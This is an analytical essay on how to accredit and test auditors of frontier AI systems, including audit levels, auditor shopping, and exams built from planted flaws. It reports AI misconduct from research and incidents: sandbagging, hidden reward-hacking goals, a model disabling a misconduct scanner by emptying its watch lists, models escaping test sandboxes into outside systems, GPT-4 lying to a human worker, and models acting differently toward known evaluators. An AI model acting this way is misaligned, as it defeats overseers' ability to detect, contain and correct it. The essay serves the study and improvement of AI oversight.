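- At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal treats this level as the peak of current practice and the minimum for frontier AI generally.
- At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
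- AAL-3 and AAL-4 demand still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out deception on any point that matters. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of these levels.

Suppose a company claims that it tests every model for dangerous knowledge of biology before its own staff may use it. An auditor at the lowest level might read the test reports the company hands over. At the next level, she could also check when staff first used each model and talk to the people who ran the tests. To reach the highest level, she would have to be sure that the company was not hiding less favorable results.

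The levels would give outsiders more information than the word "audited" alone. AAL-1 means the auditor could check little for herself, but customers might still read it as a pass mark, as people often do with "board-certified".

Brundage and his colleagues also propose that each audit finding lapse automatically once its assumptions stop holding. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. By comparison, family medicine's first certificates lasted seven years.

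The proposal includes two institutions to accredit and oversee auditors. People in the field would set up an accreditation programme, with tiers of certification and endorsements for particular specialties. Policymakers would create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the regulator that inspects company auditors. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

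With the accreditation programme alone, evaluators would be vouching for one another, much as four medical boards did through the council they formed in 1933. Adding the overseer would give the state final authority, with the advantages and dangers that the PCAOB's recent history illustrates. The evaluators could start the programme next month if they agreed on it, but a new overseer needs legislators to act, so the programme may well run unsupervised for several years.

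Brundage and his colleagues also ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of how good the audits are, and to publish it. This analysis would be useful even if the accreditation programme and the overseer were never set up, because it could catch an auditor who approves everybody.

The paper has forty-odd authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test frontier models, and of UL Solutions, a product-safety testing company. Only Brundage takes responsibility for every claim in it. Several of the other authors would probably be among the first to receive the accreditation they helped to describe. This is normal, since emergency doctors also designed their own specialty, but it is a reason to include outsiders among the people who set the requirements.

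### Audit firms ask for rules

Some of the loudest calls for accreditation come from companies that would sell the accredited service. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord leaves a critical gap by not defining who qualifies to assess an AI company, what independence means or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and customers could not tell the difference.

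Desai gives the example of an evaluator who helped design the controls under review, agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work, and says accreditation could help "where appropriate". Her firm, Schellman, is already accredited for AI management systems, so her proposals would be easier for it to meet than for a newcomer. Her argument is still sound, and she concedes that assurance firms do not automatically understand how models behave, just as technical testers do not automatically know how to audit a company's governance.

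She praises a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC that combines a standard examination of a firm's data controls with a certificate for AI agents and a new technical test every quarter. The institute also ran the peer reviews that Andersen passed. It may have learned from that, and a quarterly test is better than a review every three years.

Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, adds that rules would also protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Suppose a careful audit costs $2 million and a superficial one costs $200,000. If both satisfy the accord and customers cannot tell them apart, a developer has little reason to pay ten times as much unless it wants a careful assessment for its own use. The careful firms then have to cut corners or leave the market.

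A developer can also shop for a favourable opinion. Suppose five firms offer audits, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a company whose controls don't work. If the company hires one firm and has to publish whatever it finds, the chance of a pass is 20%. If it can try the firms one after another and publish only a favourable report, and the firms make their mistakes independently, the chance is

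1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

If each auditor independently had a 20% chance of wrongly approving a system, a developer able to try ten firms would have an 89% chance of finding one that approved it. Rapidly increasing the number of auditors, as Brundage and his colleagues recommend, would make this kind of auditor shopping easier unless somebody prevents it. Minimum qualifications would reduce the 20% but would not stop developers from shopping. A public list of every engagement, including those that end without a report, would address shopping directly, because readers would see that four auditors had come and gone before the fifth gave its approval. Brundage and his colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for the same purpose.

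### Who pays, and whether the state should test

People who fear capture doubt that any auditor can stay independent while the company it audits chooses and pays it. Brundage and his colleagues share much of this worry. They note that developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely learns, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Among other measures, they propose cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, and a search for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

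The people who know most about testing frontier models often learned it at the companies that make them. A cooling-off period that barred them from audits for two years after leaving would make the first auditors more independent but less skilled. A narrower rule might exclude fewer skilled people. Someone who has left one developer could audit its competitors immediately, as long as she had sold any shares in her old employer, since she would be judging its rivals.

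Insurers are one alternative source of money. Fire insurers funded the organisation behind UL Solutions when it began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. They paid when buildings burned down, so they wanted strict tests. An insurer of AI risks would have the same incentive, but only for harms that it covers, so the proposal asks governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from their policies. Insurers also can't help with a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt them.

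Other critics think audits are the wrong remedy. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. One advantage of liability is that a court can often see who was harmed without judging the quality of an audit. But liability applies after the harm, and a victim still has to prove what went wrong inside the company. Germer (2026), discussing a federal bill in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Such records would help a court as much as an auditor.

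Governments could also do the testing themselves. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the safety-critical evaluations that need the deepest access to a model. They would leave governance and security audits, and tests that only require talking to the model, mostly to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this, as it does for nuclear safety. Brundage and colleagues prefer not to rely entirely on governments, which may lack the necessary expertise, capacity and speed.

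Britain has shown that a government can hire the expertise. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, recruited researchers from the leading AI companies and tests some of their models before release. Developers do not pay it, but it depends on their cooperation for early access, which may be as valuable to it as a fee is to a private auditor. A public body with the legal power to demand access would not depend on the companies in this way, though voters would then have to trust the government not to soften the results for a favoured company. Each arrangement leaves the evaluator open to pressure from someone, so a country may be safest with both a public tester and private ones that can contradict it.

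### How today's evaluators earned trust

The evaluators whom developers already use had no credentials when they started. METR, perhaps the best known, began as a small team led by Beth Barnes at a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. Both had worked at OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI let the team test GPT-4 before its release, to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources. They found that it could not do so reliably, though in one exercise it persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have poor eyesight. OpenAI described the work in its report on the model. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, became known in a similar way for testing whether models deceive their users.

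Evaluators of frontier AI acquired their standing much as the masters of Bologna did, but faster. People in the AI companies knew them personally, invited them in and published their findings, and journalists and officials then began to treat the evaluators as authorities. The evaluators also publish many of their methods, which other researchers can then criticise.

In Goldman's terms, the AI companies acted as meta-experts, and they had an interest in the outcome. A developer can stop inviting an evaluator whose reports it dislikes, without explaining why. Repeated invitations are therefore evidence both that an evaluator is competent enough to be useful and that developers tolerate its reports, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

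Evaluators' track records are of limited help in judging their competence. An evaluator who had declared every model incapable of causing a catastrophe would have been right every time so far, even without having tested one. Judgments about smaller failures are easier to check, because models do misbehave and people notice. Even there, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

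### Candidates for founding examiners

Someone who wanted to start certifying AI auditors next year could choose the first examiners for their skills, because older fields already cover parts of the job.

She could borrow accountants and security auditors to examine a company's controls and records, since they know how to check whether people follow a written procedure. She could choose people to evaluate attacks on computer systems by whether they have reported flaws that the software's makers then confirmed and repaired, a record outsiders can read. Biosecurity specialists could judge questions about dangerous biology, where the correct answers come from laboratories rather than the AI industry.

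The new part of the job is judging the models themselves, for example whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. No older field teaches this, so the examiners would have to come from METR, Apollo, Transluce, the government institutes and the developers' own safety teams. Like the 24 emergency doctors who ran the first oral examinations, they would be uncertified themselves. The same precautions would help, along with a rule that examiners can't judge candidates from their own organisations.

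Developers can also examine one another. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models and published the results. Competitors have the skill to do this and, unlike peer reviewers in accounting, a motive to find faults. But they also have a motive to go easy if they expect the same treatment in return, so they would be more useful as a source of difficult test cases than as voting members of a board.

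The first examination should test whether candidates can keep a model contained while testing it for dangerous abilities, because a lack of this skill has already caused damage. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. Any candidate can describe how she would contain a model. A practical exercise in which she has to find a hidden gap in the test environment before she starts would be harder to bluff, and an outsider could understand the result.

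The founder would probably also want the state institutes on the board, much as the emergency doctors had to accept directors from older specialties. Some of the institutes' staff come from the same companies, so they share some of the industry's assumptions, but the institutes do not need its fees. No choice of examiners solves the separate problem of judging a system that outperforms them.

She does not have long, because the audits will create their own insiders. A firm that wins a contract under the accord in December 2026 only has to satisfy the company that hires it, and it will probably engage a few AI safety specialists to do the work. By January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, it will have a year of experience employing such people, which is part of what the Illinois test counts as competence. The companies would then have opened a practice track with no examination at the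 end. If somebody kept a firm's early reports and compared them with the incidents that followed, the comparison could show whether the firm deserved to use that track.

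## Testing evaluators of AI systems that outperform every examiner

An examiner in emergency medicine can mark an answer about heart attacks because she knows the subject. An accreditor of AI evaluators may not know enough to check an evaluator's work. Suppose an AI system designs a drug and an evaluator reports that it is safe. If no human can tell whether the drug is safe, the accreditor cannot tell whether the evaluator was right.

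An examiner doesn't have to outperform an AI system to test its evaluator. She only needs cases where she knows what the evaluator should have concluded. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, and she can plant others herself. Where she can neither check an answer nor plant one, evaluators may get help from other AI systems, but then someone has to judge that help.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

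On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about rules that use addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a rule measures how much it stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule is reversible, so no two points can end up in the same place.

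Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find a rule that breaks the conjecture. It turns the numbers x, y and z into

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm that the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, w = 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes some calculus, or a few seconds on a computer.

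The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why such a rule is hard to find. For a typical rule of this size, the determinant could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must vanish. A polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to succeed.

Nobody had to ask whether Fable was a competent mathematician, because outsiders could check the result immediately, as they can check whether a repair worked. They still depend on mathematicians to tell them that the conjecture rules out such a collision, but mathematicians had settled the conjecture's wording decades before anyone knew the answer.

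Experts can take months to follow a long mathematical proof. A proof checker such as Lean removes much of this work. The author writes both the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a small program at the core of Lean accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. A reader who trusts this program doesn't have to follow the proof, but errors are still possible.

The checker itself may be faulty. One remedy is to use a second checker written by other people. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked Alpöge's rule in the program Isabelle. Lean versions had appeared on the day of the announcement. A false result would now get through only if both programs had faults that missed the same mistake. An author can also slip an extra assumption into a proof, but Lean will list its assumptions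 on request.

The formal statement may also differ from the claim that people care about. The Jacobian conjecture concerns ordinary numbers, but a careless formal statement might also allow arithmetic that wraps round after three, like a clock with only the hours 0, 1 and 2. In that arithmetic, the rule x − x³ has the determinant 1 − 3x², which equals 1 everywhere because 3 counts as 0, but it sends 0, 1 and 2 all to 0. Lean would rightly accept this as a disproof of the careless statement, but it has no bearing on the real conjecture.

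An accreditor can test for this skill by, for example, giving candidates twenty formal statements, each beside a claim in plain English, and asking which pairs match. The statements are usually much shorter than the proofs, so a few mathematicians could agree on the right answers beforehand, even if they couldn't follow the proofs.

A report that an AI system has misbehaved is also easy to check. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which someone asks a model to repair a crashed program that scans for signs of AI misconduct. The model gets it running again by emptying the lists of things to scan for. You don't need to be an expert to see that the repaired program can no longer detect misconduct.

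When an evaluator reports no flaws, outsiders can't tell from the report whether the evaluator was careful or lazy. To tell the two apart, the accreditor has to know how often each evaluator misses flaws that are present.

### Models with a planted flaw

Organisers test laboratories using water with a known amount of lead added, and researchers test evaluators of AI models in a similar way. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and another team, which does not know the flaw, tries to find it.

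In an early auditing game in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four human teams discovered this. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its internal workings or training data.

Anthropic then had AI agents audit the same model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and that it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and having another pool their findings raised the rate to 42%. A different agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read its many suspicious transcripts.

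*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a much harder task. Sandbagging means doing badly on a test on purpose, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. Three or four investigators, with 160 working hours between them, classified one of the five correctly. They wrongly flagged all three sound models, and the only model they said they would confidently release was a sandbagger. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

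Treutlein and colleagues got a far better result, also with five models, of which three would sabotage Anthropic's work and two were sound. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and one researcher used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. But the three sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, which probably explains much of the difference.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of planted flaws, with 14 hidden behaviours spread across 56 models. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent questions each model and then makes ten guesses at what is wrong. It succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best added tool, which used another AI system to write varied openings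 for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the agent's success rate by giving it false leads.

| Test | Investigators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first game (2025) | Four human teams | Three found the flaw |
| Anthropic, same model | AI agents | 13% of runs, or 42% when pooled |
| Taylor and colleagues | 3–4 people, 160 hours, then 80 more with retraining | 1 of 5 models right, then 2 of 5 |
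| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent, two hours | 5 of 5 models right |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent, ten guesses | 35.5% of runs, or 58.0% with the best tool |

The agent in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so current agents can probably do better. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the investigators, because they depend on how hard the other side tried to hide the flaws. An accreditor who wants to compare candidates has to test them all on the same models.

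### How many planted flaws make a test

Suppose a candidate finds 8 out of 10 planted flaws. Her success rate looks like 80%, but with only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If her true rate were 44%, she would find eight or more by luck only one time in forty. If it were 97%, she would find eight or fewer about as rarely.

Proving that someone hardly ever misses takes far more cases. If a candidate misses 5% of flaws, the chance that she finds n in a row is

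0.95ⁿ.

An evaluator who misses 5% of known flaws has a 0.95^n chance of finding all n flaws in a test, and this chance first drops below 5% when n is 59. So an accreditor who wants to be 95% sure that an evaluator's miss rate is under 5% needs to see the evaluator find 59 flaws without a miss. If she allows one miss, she needs 93 cases. To show a miss rate under 1%, she needs 299 finds without a miss.

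The test would also fail many good candidates. Someone who misses only 2% of flaws has about a 30% chance of finding 59 in a row. A longer examination that tolerates a few misses would be fairer, but it would need even more models.

With 56 models, AuditBench is slightly too small even for the basic version. The models also share 14 behaviours, and an investigator who has found flattery in one model will look for it in the next. If we count each behaviour as one case, a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above 19%.

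An evaluator who condemned every model would never miss a flawed one, so an examination has to include sound models too, as the games with five models did. AuditBench can't measure false alarms because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Suppose that 10 of every 100 real models are flawed, and that an evaluator flags 8 of them along with 27 of the 90 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of her warnings are then justified, and developers will soon ignore her.

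### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, whereas a natural flaw may arise from all of a model's training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this difference may make planted flaws easier to find. They cite *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), in which an AI agent that compared a model's internal signals before and after narrow training identified the subject of that training much better than agents that could only ask the model questions.

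Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and some had lost the ability to explain a decision. An investigator who asked one of these models why it had made a decision got no useful answer, which wouldn't happen with a product that people use.

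Wang and colleagues studied 19 models with planted flaws and found that a common tool for reading a model's internal signals worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities. They recommend averaging the altered model with the original, which keeps the flaw but restores some of the lost abilities. They also planted flaws that a real product might pick up, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman.

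A candidate's score on planted flaws could overstate or understate their ability to find natural ones, and nobody has measured by how much. Developers could help measure this, because they sometimes discover a flaw during training and discard that version of the model. A discarded version with a natural flaw and a known diagnosis would make a good examination question, though such questions would still favour flaws that somebody was able to find.

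### Judges who know less than the system

Examiners often can't build a known answer into a test or quickly check the answer they get. One proposal for these cases is debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than either. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is just as capable. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong.

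*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test on members of the public, some with mainstream views on COVID-19 and some with sceptical ones. Both groups judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from AI systems.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped the judges, while a single adviser did not. Even with debate, the judges got three in ten questions wrong, although scientists had already settled the answers.

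The benefit of debate may also be smaller where it matters most. In many experiments the judge cannot see a passage that both debaters have read, and a debater can supply the missing information by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that gains over consultancy were smaller in earlier work on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge was a weaker model and lacked ability as well. Human examiners of a system that outperforms them are more like those weaker judges. The paper itself studies subjects with checkable answers and finds that debate does help weaker models reward correct work by stronger ones.

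A later experiment had less encouraging results for AI judges, though people did better. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a judge who already knows the answer can make debate look useful when it contributed nothing, so the experiment accounted for judges' prior beliefs. Without that adjustment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

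Weak supervisors can also train stronger systems. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and many of those answers were wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than the weaker model, at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but not as well as it did when trained on correct answers.

The researchers could score all of these experiments only because they knew the answers. An accreditor can also test a candidate against known answers, by having the candidate judge debates in a field he knows nothing about, such as tax law, and having tax lawyers mark the verdicts. She would need about 240 questions to tell a judge who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

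A pass would show that the candidate can use debate to reach the level of the tax lawyers. It would be only indirect evidence of ability beyond that level. The debaters may share a mistake that no lawyer has noticed, or one of them may win by arguing better rather than by being right, and nobody could tell that the verdict was wrong.

### AI systems as evaluators

Some developers now leave most of the examining to AI systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which a leading AI model plays the auditor for up to 60 turns and simulates every tool that the audited model tries to use. An AI judge scores the audited model's conduct from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as an attempted or actual violation. A third AI system looks for signs that the audited model realised it was being tested. Beam's developer warns that these audits measure how often a model takes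 an opportunity to misbehave in an invented scenario, and don't establish that it would act the same way in real use.

An AI evaluator can take the same examination repeatedly, which is a great advantage for an accreditor. A human team can't replay an auditing game once it has learned the answer, but an agent can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on every model with every set of tools. Repeated runs show how much luck affects results on a given flaw, but they don't replace tests on new flaws, because an agent run many times on 14 behaviours has still been tested on only 14. Any certificate should also name the version tested, because the next version may do better or worse.

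The agents also have weaknesses. In the sabotage game, the agent's summaries of individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage correctly. But it mentioned the problem in its overall report for only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence got lost among thousands of other odd conversations. The human researcher caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

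A more serious worry is that an AI evaluator may have the same flaw as the model it examines. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", language models adapted to read another model's internal signals and answer questions about them. One model was fixated on Italian food and another on military submarines. An oracle built from each model detected the other's fixation but often missed its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 more models trained to keep a secret word.

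This is the AI version of plates that share a saddle shape, and it limits what agreement between evaluators is worth. Suppose that a share s of all flaws lies in a blind spot common to every evaluator from one family, and that each evaluator independently misses a share m of the others. The chance that k evaluators all miss a given flaw is

s + (1 − s) × mᵏ.

Suppose all the evaluators miss the same 5% of flaws, and each independently misses 10% of the rest. One evaluator then misses 14.5% of flaws, two miss 6%, three miss 5.1%, and ten still miss 5%. The second evaluator is well worth having, but the fourth and later ones add almost nothing, much like Goldman's blind followers, whose agreement adds no evidence. An evaluator from another developer may have a different blind spot, though most large models learn from much of the same text, and some learn from one another's output.

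An accreditor could measure s by copying the design of the experiment with the oracles. She would plant one flaw in both the evaluator and the model under test, plant a different flaw in a second model, and compare how often the evaluator finds each. A developer that audits its models with its own AI systems should have to pass this test before anyone relies on its audits.

### When the answer key is wrong

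All of these tests need correct answers, and the AI industry has had trouble with the answers to its own tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each reviewed by three experts, that developers used for years to compare models. Each problem comes from a real repair to a public program, and a model passes if its repair satisfies automatic checks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports on 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. One, for example, rejected any solution that did not use the function name `get_annotation`, which the programmer had no way of knowing. Other tests checked for repairs that nobody had asked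 for.

If those 82 problems are nearly impossible to solve honestly, an excellent programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so the test could measure little further improvement.

OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of the problems or solutions from memory, since the programs are public and developers train on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. An accreditor could check for this kind of exposure by including a few impossible questions, because a candidate who gets them right has probably seen the answers.

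OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents with a human supervisor were useful but less strict than panels of five engineers, flagging 200 of the 731 public problems to the engineers' 249. The two groups differed most on overly lenient checks, which the engineers picked as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did.

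Errors in a test's answer key matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose 4% of the approved answers are wrong. A system that gets 20% of questions wrong will disagree with the key on roughly 24%, and the system will be wrong in five out of six of those cases. A system that gets 1% wrong will disagree on about 5%, and the key will be wrong in four out of five. An examiner who marks every disagreement as the system's error would then learn little about the system. She should treat each disagreement as a possible error in the key, and ask the system for an argument that people can check.

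### Models that respond to who is asking

The other difficulty is that a model may treat an evaluator differently from an ordinary user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce studied this in *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026) by giving Claude models the name, email address and job of the person they were supposedly working for. The 280 identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known AI researchers, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity.

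On average, the model answered well-known AI researchers slightly differently from ordinary people. Its stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower for the researchers, and it marked other answers slightly more harshly. Some individual effects were larger. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, stated confidence fell by 5 points, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry, suspicion rose by 14 points.

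Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from several developers, and 22 of them reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users. Some of these differences could be chance, but none of the significant ones went the other way. The effects are modest, and the researchers found nothing obviously harmful. But famous evaluators who test models under their own names are measuring how the models treat famous evaluators, which may differ from how they treat other users.

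The models rarely gave any sign of this. In the main experiment, their written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic mention such things less than older ones did, though their behaviour still shifts. This is a problem for audits like Beam's, which look for awareness of testing in the model's reasoning and final answer, and so may miss it when the model doesn't write it down.

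Evaluators can reduce the risk that a model treats them differently from other users by asking the same questions under several ordinary identities and comparing the answers. An accreditor can test whether they do this with one of the behaviours planted in AuditBench, which is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The AI agent rarely noticed this just by talking to the model. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users kept saying that they worked for Anthropic. A board could train a model to favour a candidate's own employer and see whether the candidate notices.

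### What an accreditor can certify today

| Skill | Test | Can she certify it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof, a counterexample or a reported break-in | A mixture of sound and faulty ones | Yes |
| Telling whether a formal statement matches a claim | Short pairs, some of them mismatched | Yes |
| Noticing that a model treats testers differently | A model that favours the candidate's employer | Yes, for planted cases |
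| Finding flaws without false alarms | Flawed and sound models, without labels | Yes, for the kinds of flaw in the test |
| Judging answers beyond her own knowledge with AI help | Questions that experts in another field can settle | Only up to those experts' level |
| Establishing that a model has no hidden flaw | None | No |

The fourth row is the central part of the job, and testing people on it takes a long time. The investigators in the sandbagging game spent 32 working hours on each model in the first phase. At that pace, 59 flawed models would take one person almost 1,900 hours, or about a year, not counting any sound models. A board could accept weaker evidence and disclose that it had. Finding 14 flawed models without a miss is enough to show a success rate above 80%, and would take about eleven weeks at the same pace. Candidates who work with an AI agent, as the researcher in the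 sabotage game did, might need only days.

The certificate should then record what the candidate did, for example "Found 14 of 14 planted flaws of the following kinds, and cleared 12 of 14 sound models, in November 2026." A regulator can use that statement, and a later test can contradict it. A certificate that said only "Qualified AI auditor" might lead people to assume that the last row of the table applies.

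Nobody can test evaluators on the flaws in the last row, because whoever plants the flaws can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Evaluators who pass one year can help devise harder flaws for the next, much as earlier thermometers helped people make better ones. This could move many flaws into the testable rows, but it cannot show that none remain in the last. An accreditor should therefore refuse to certify that a developer's newest model has no hidden flaws, however good her evaluators are.
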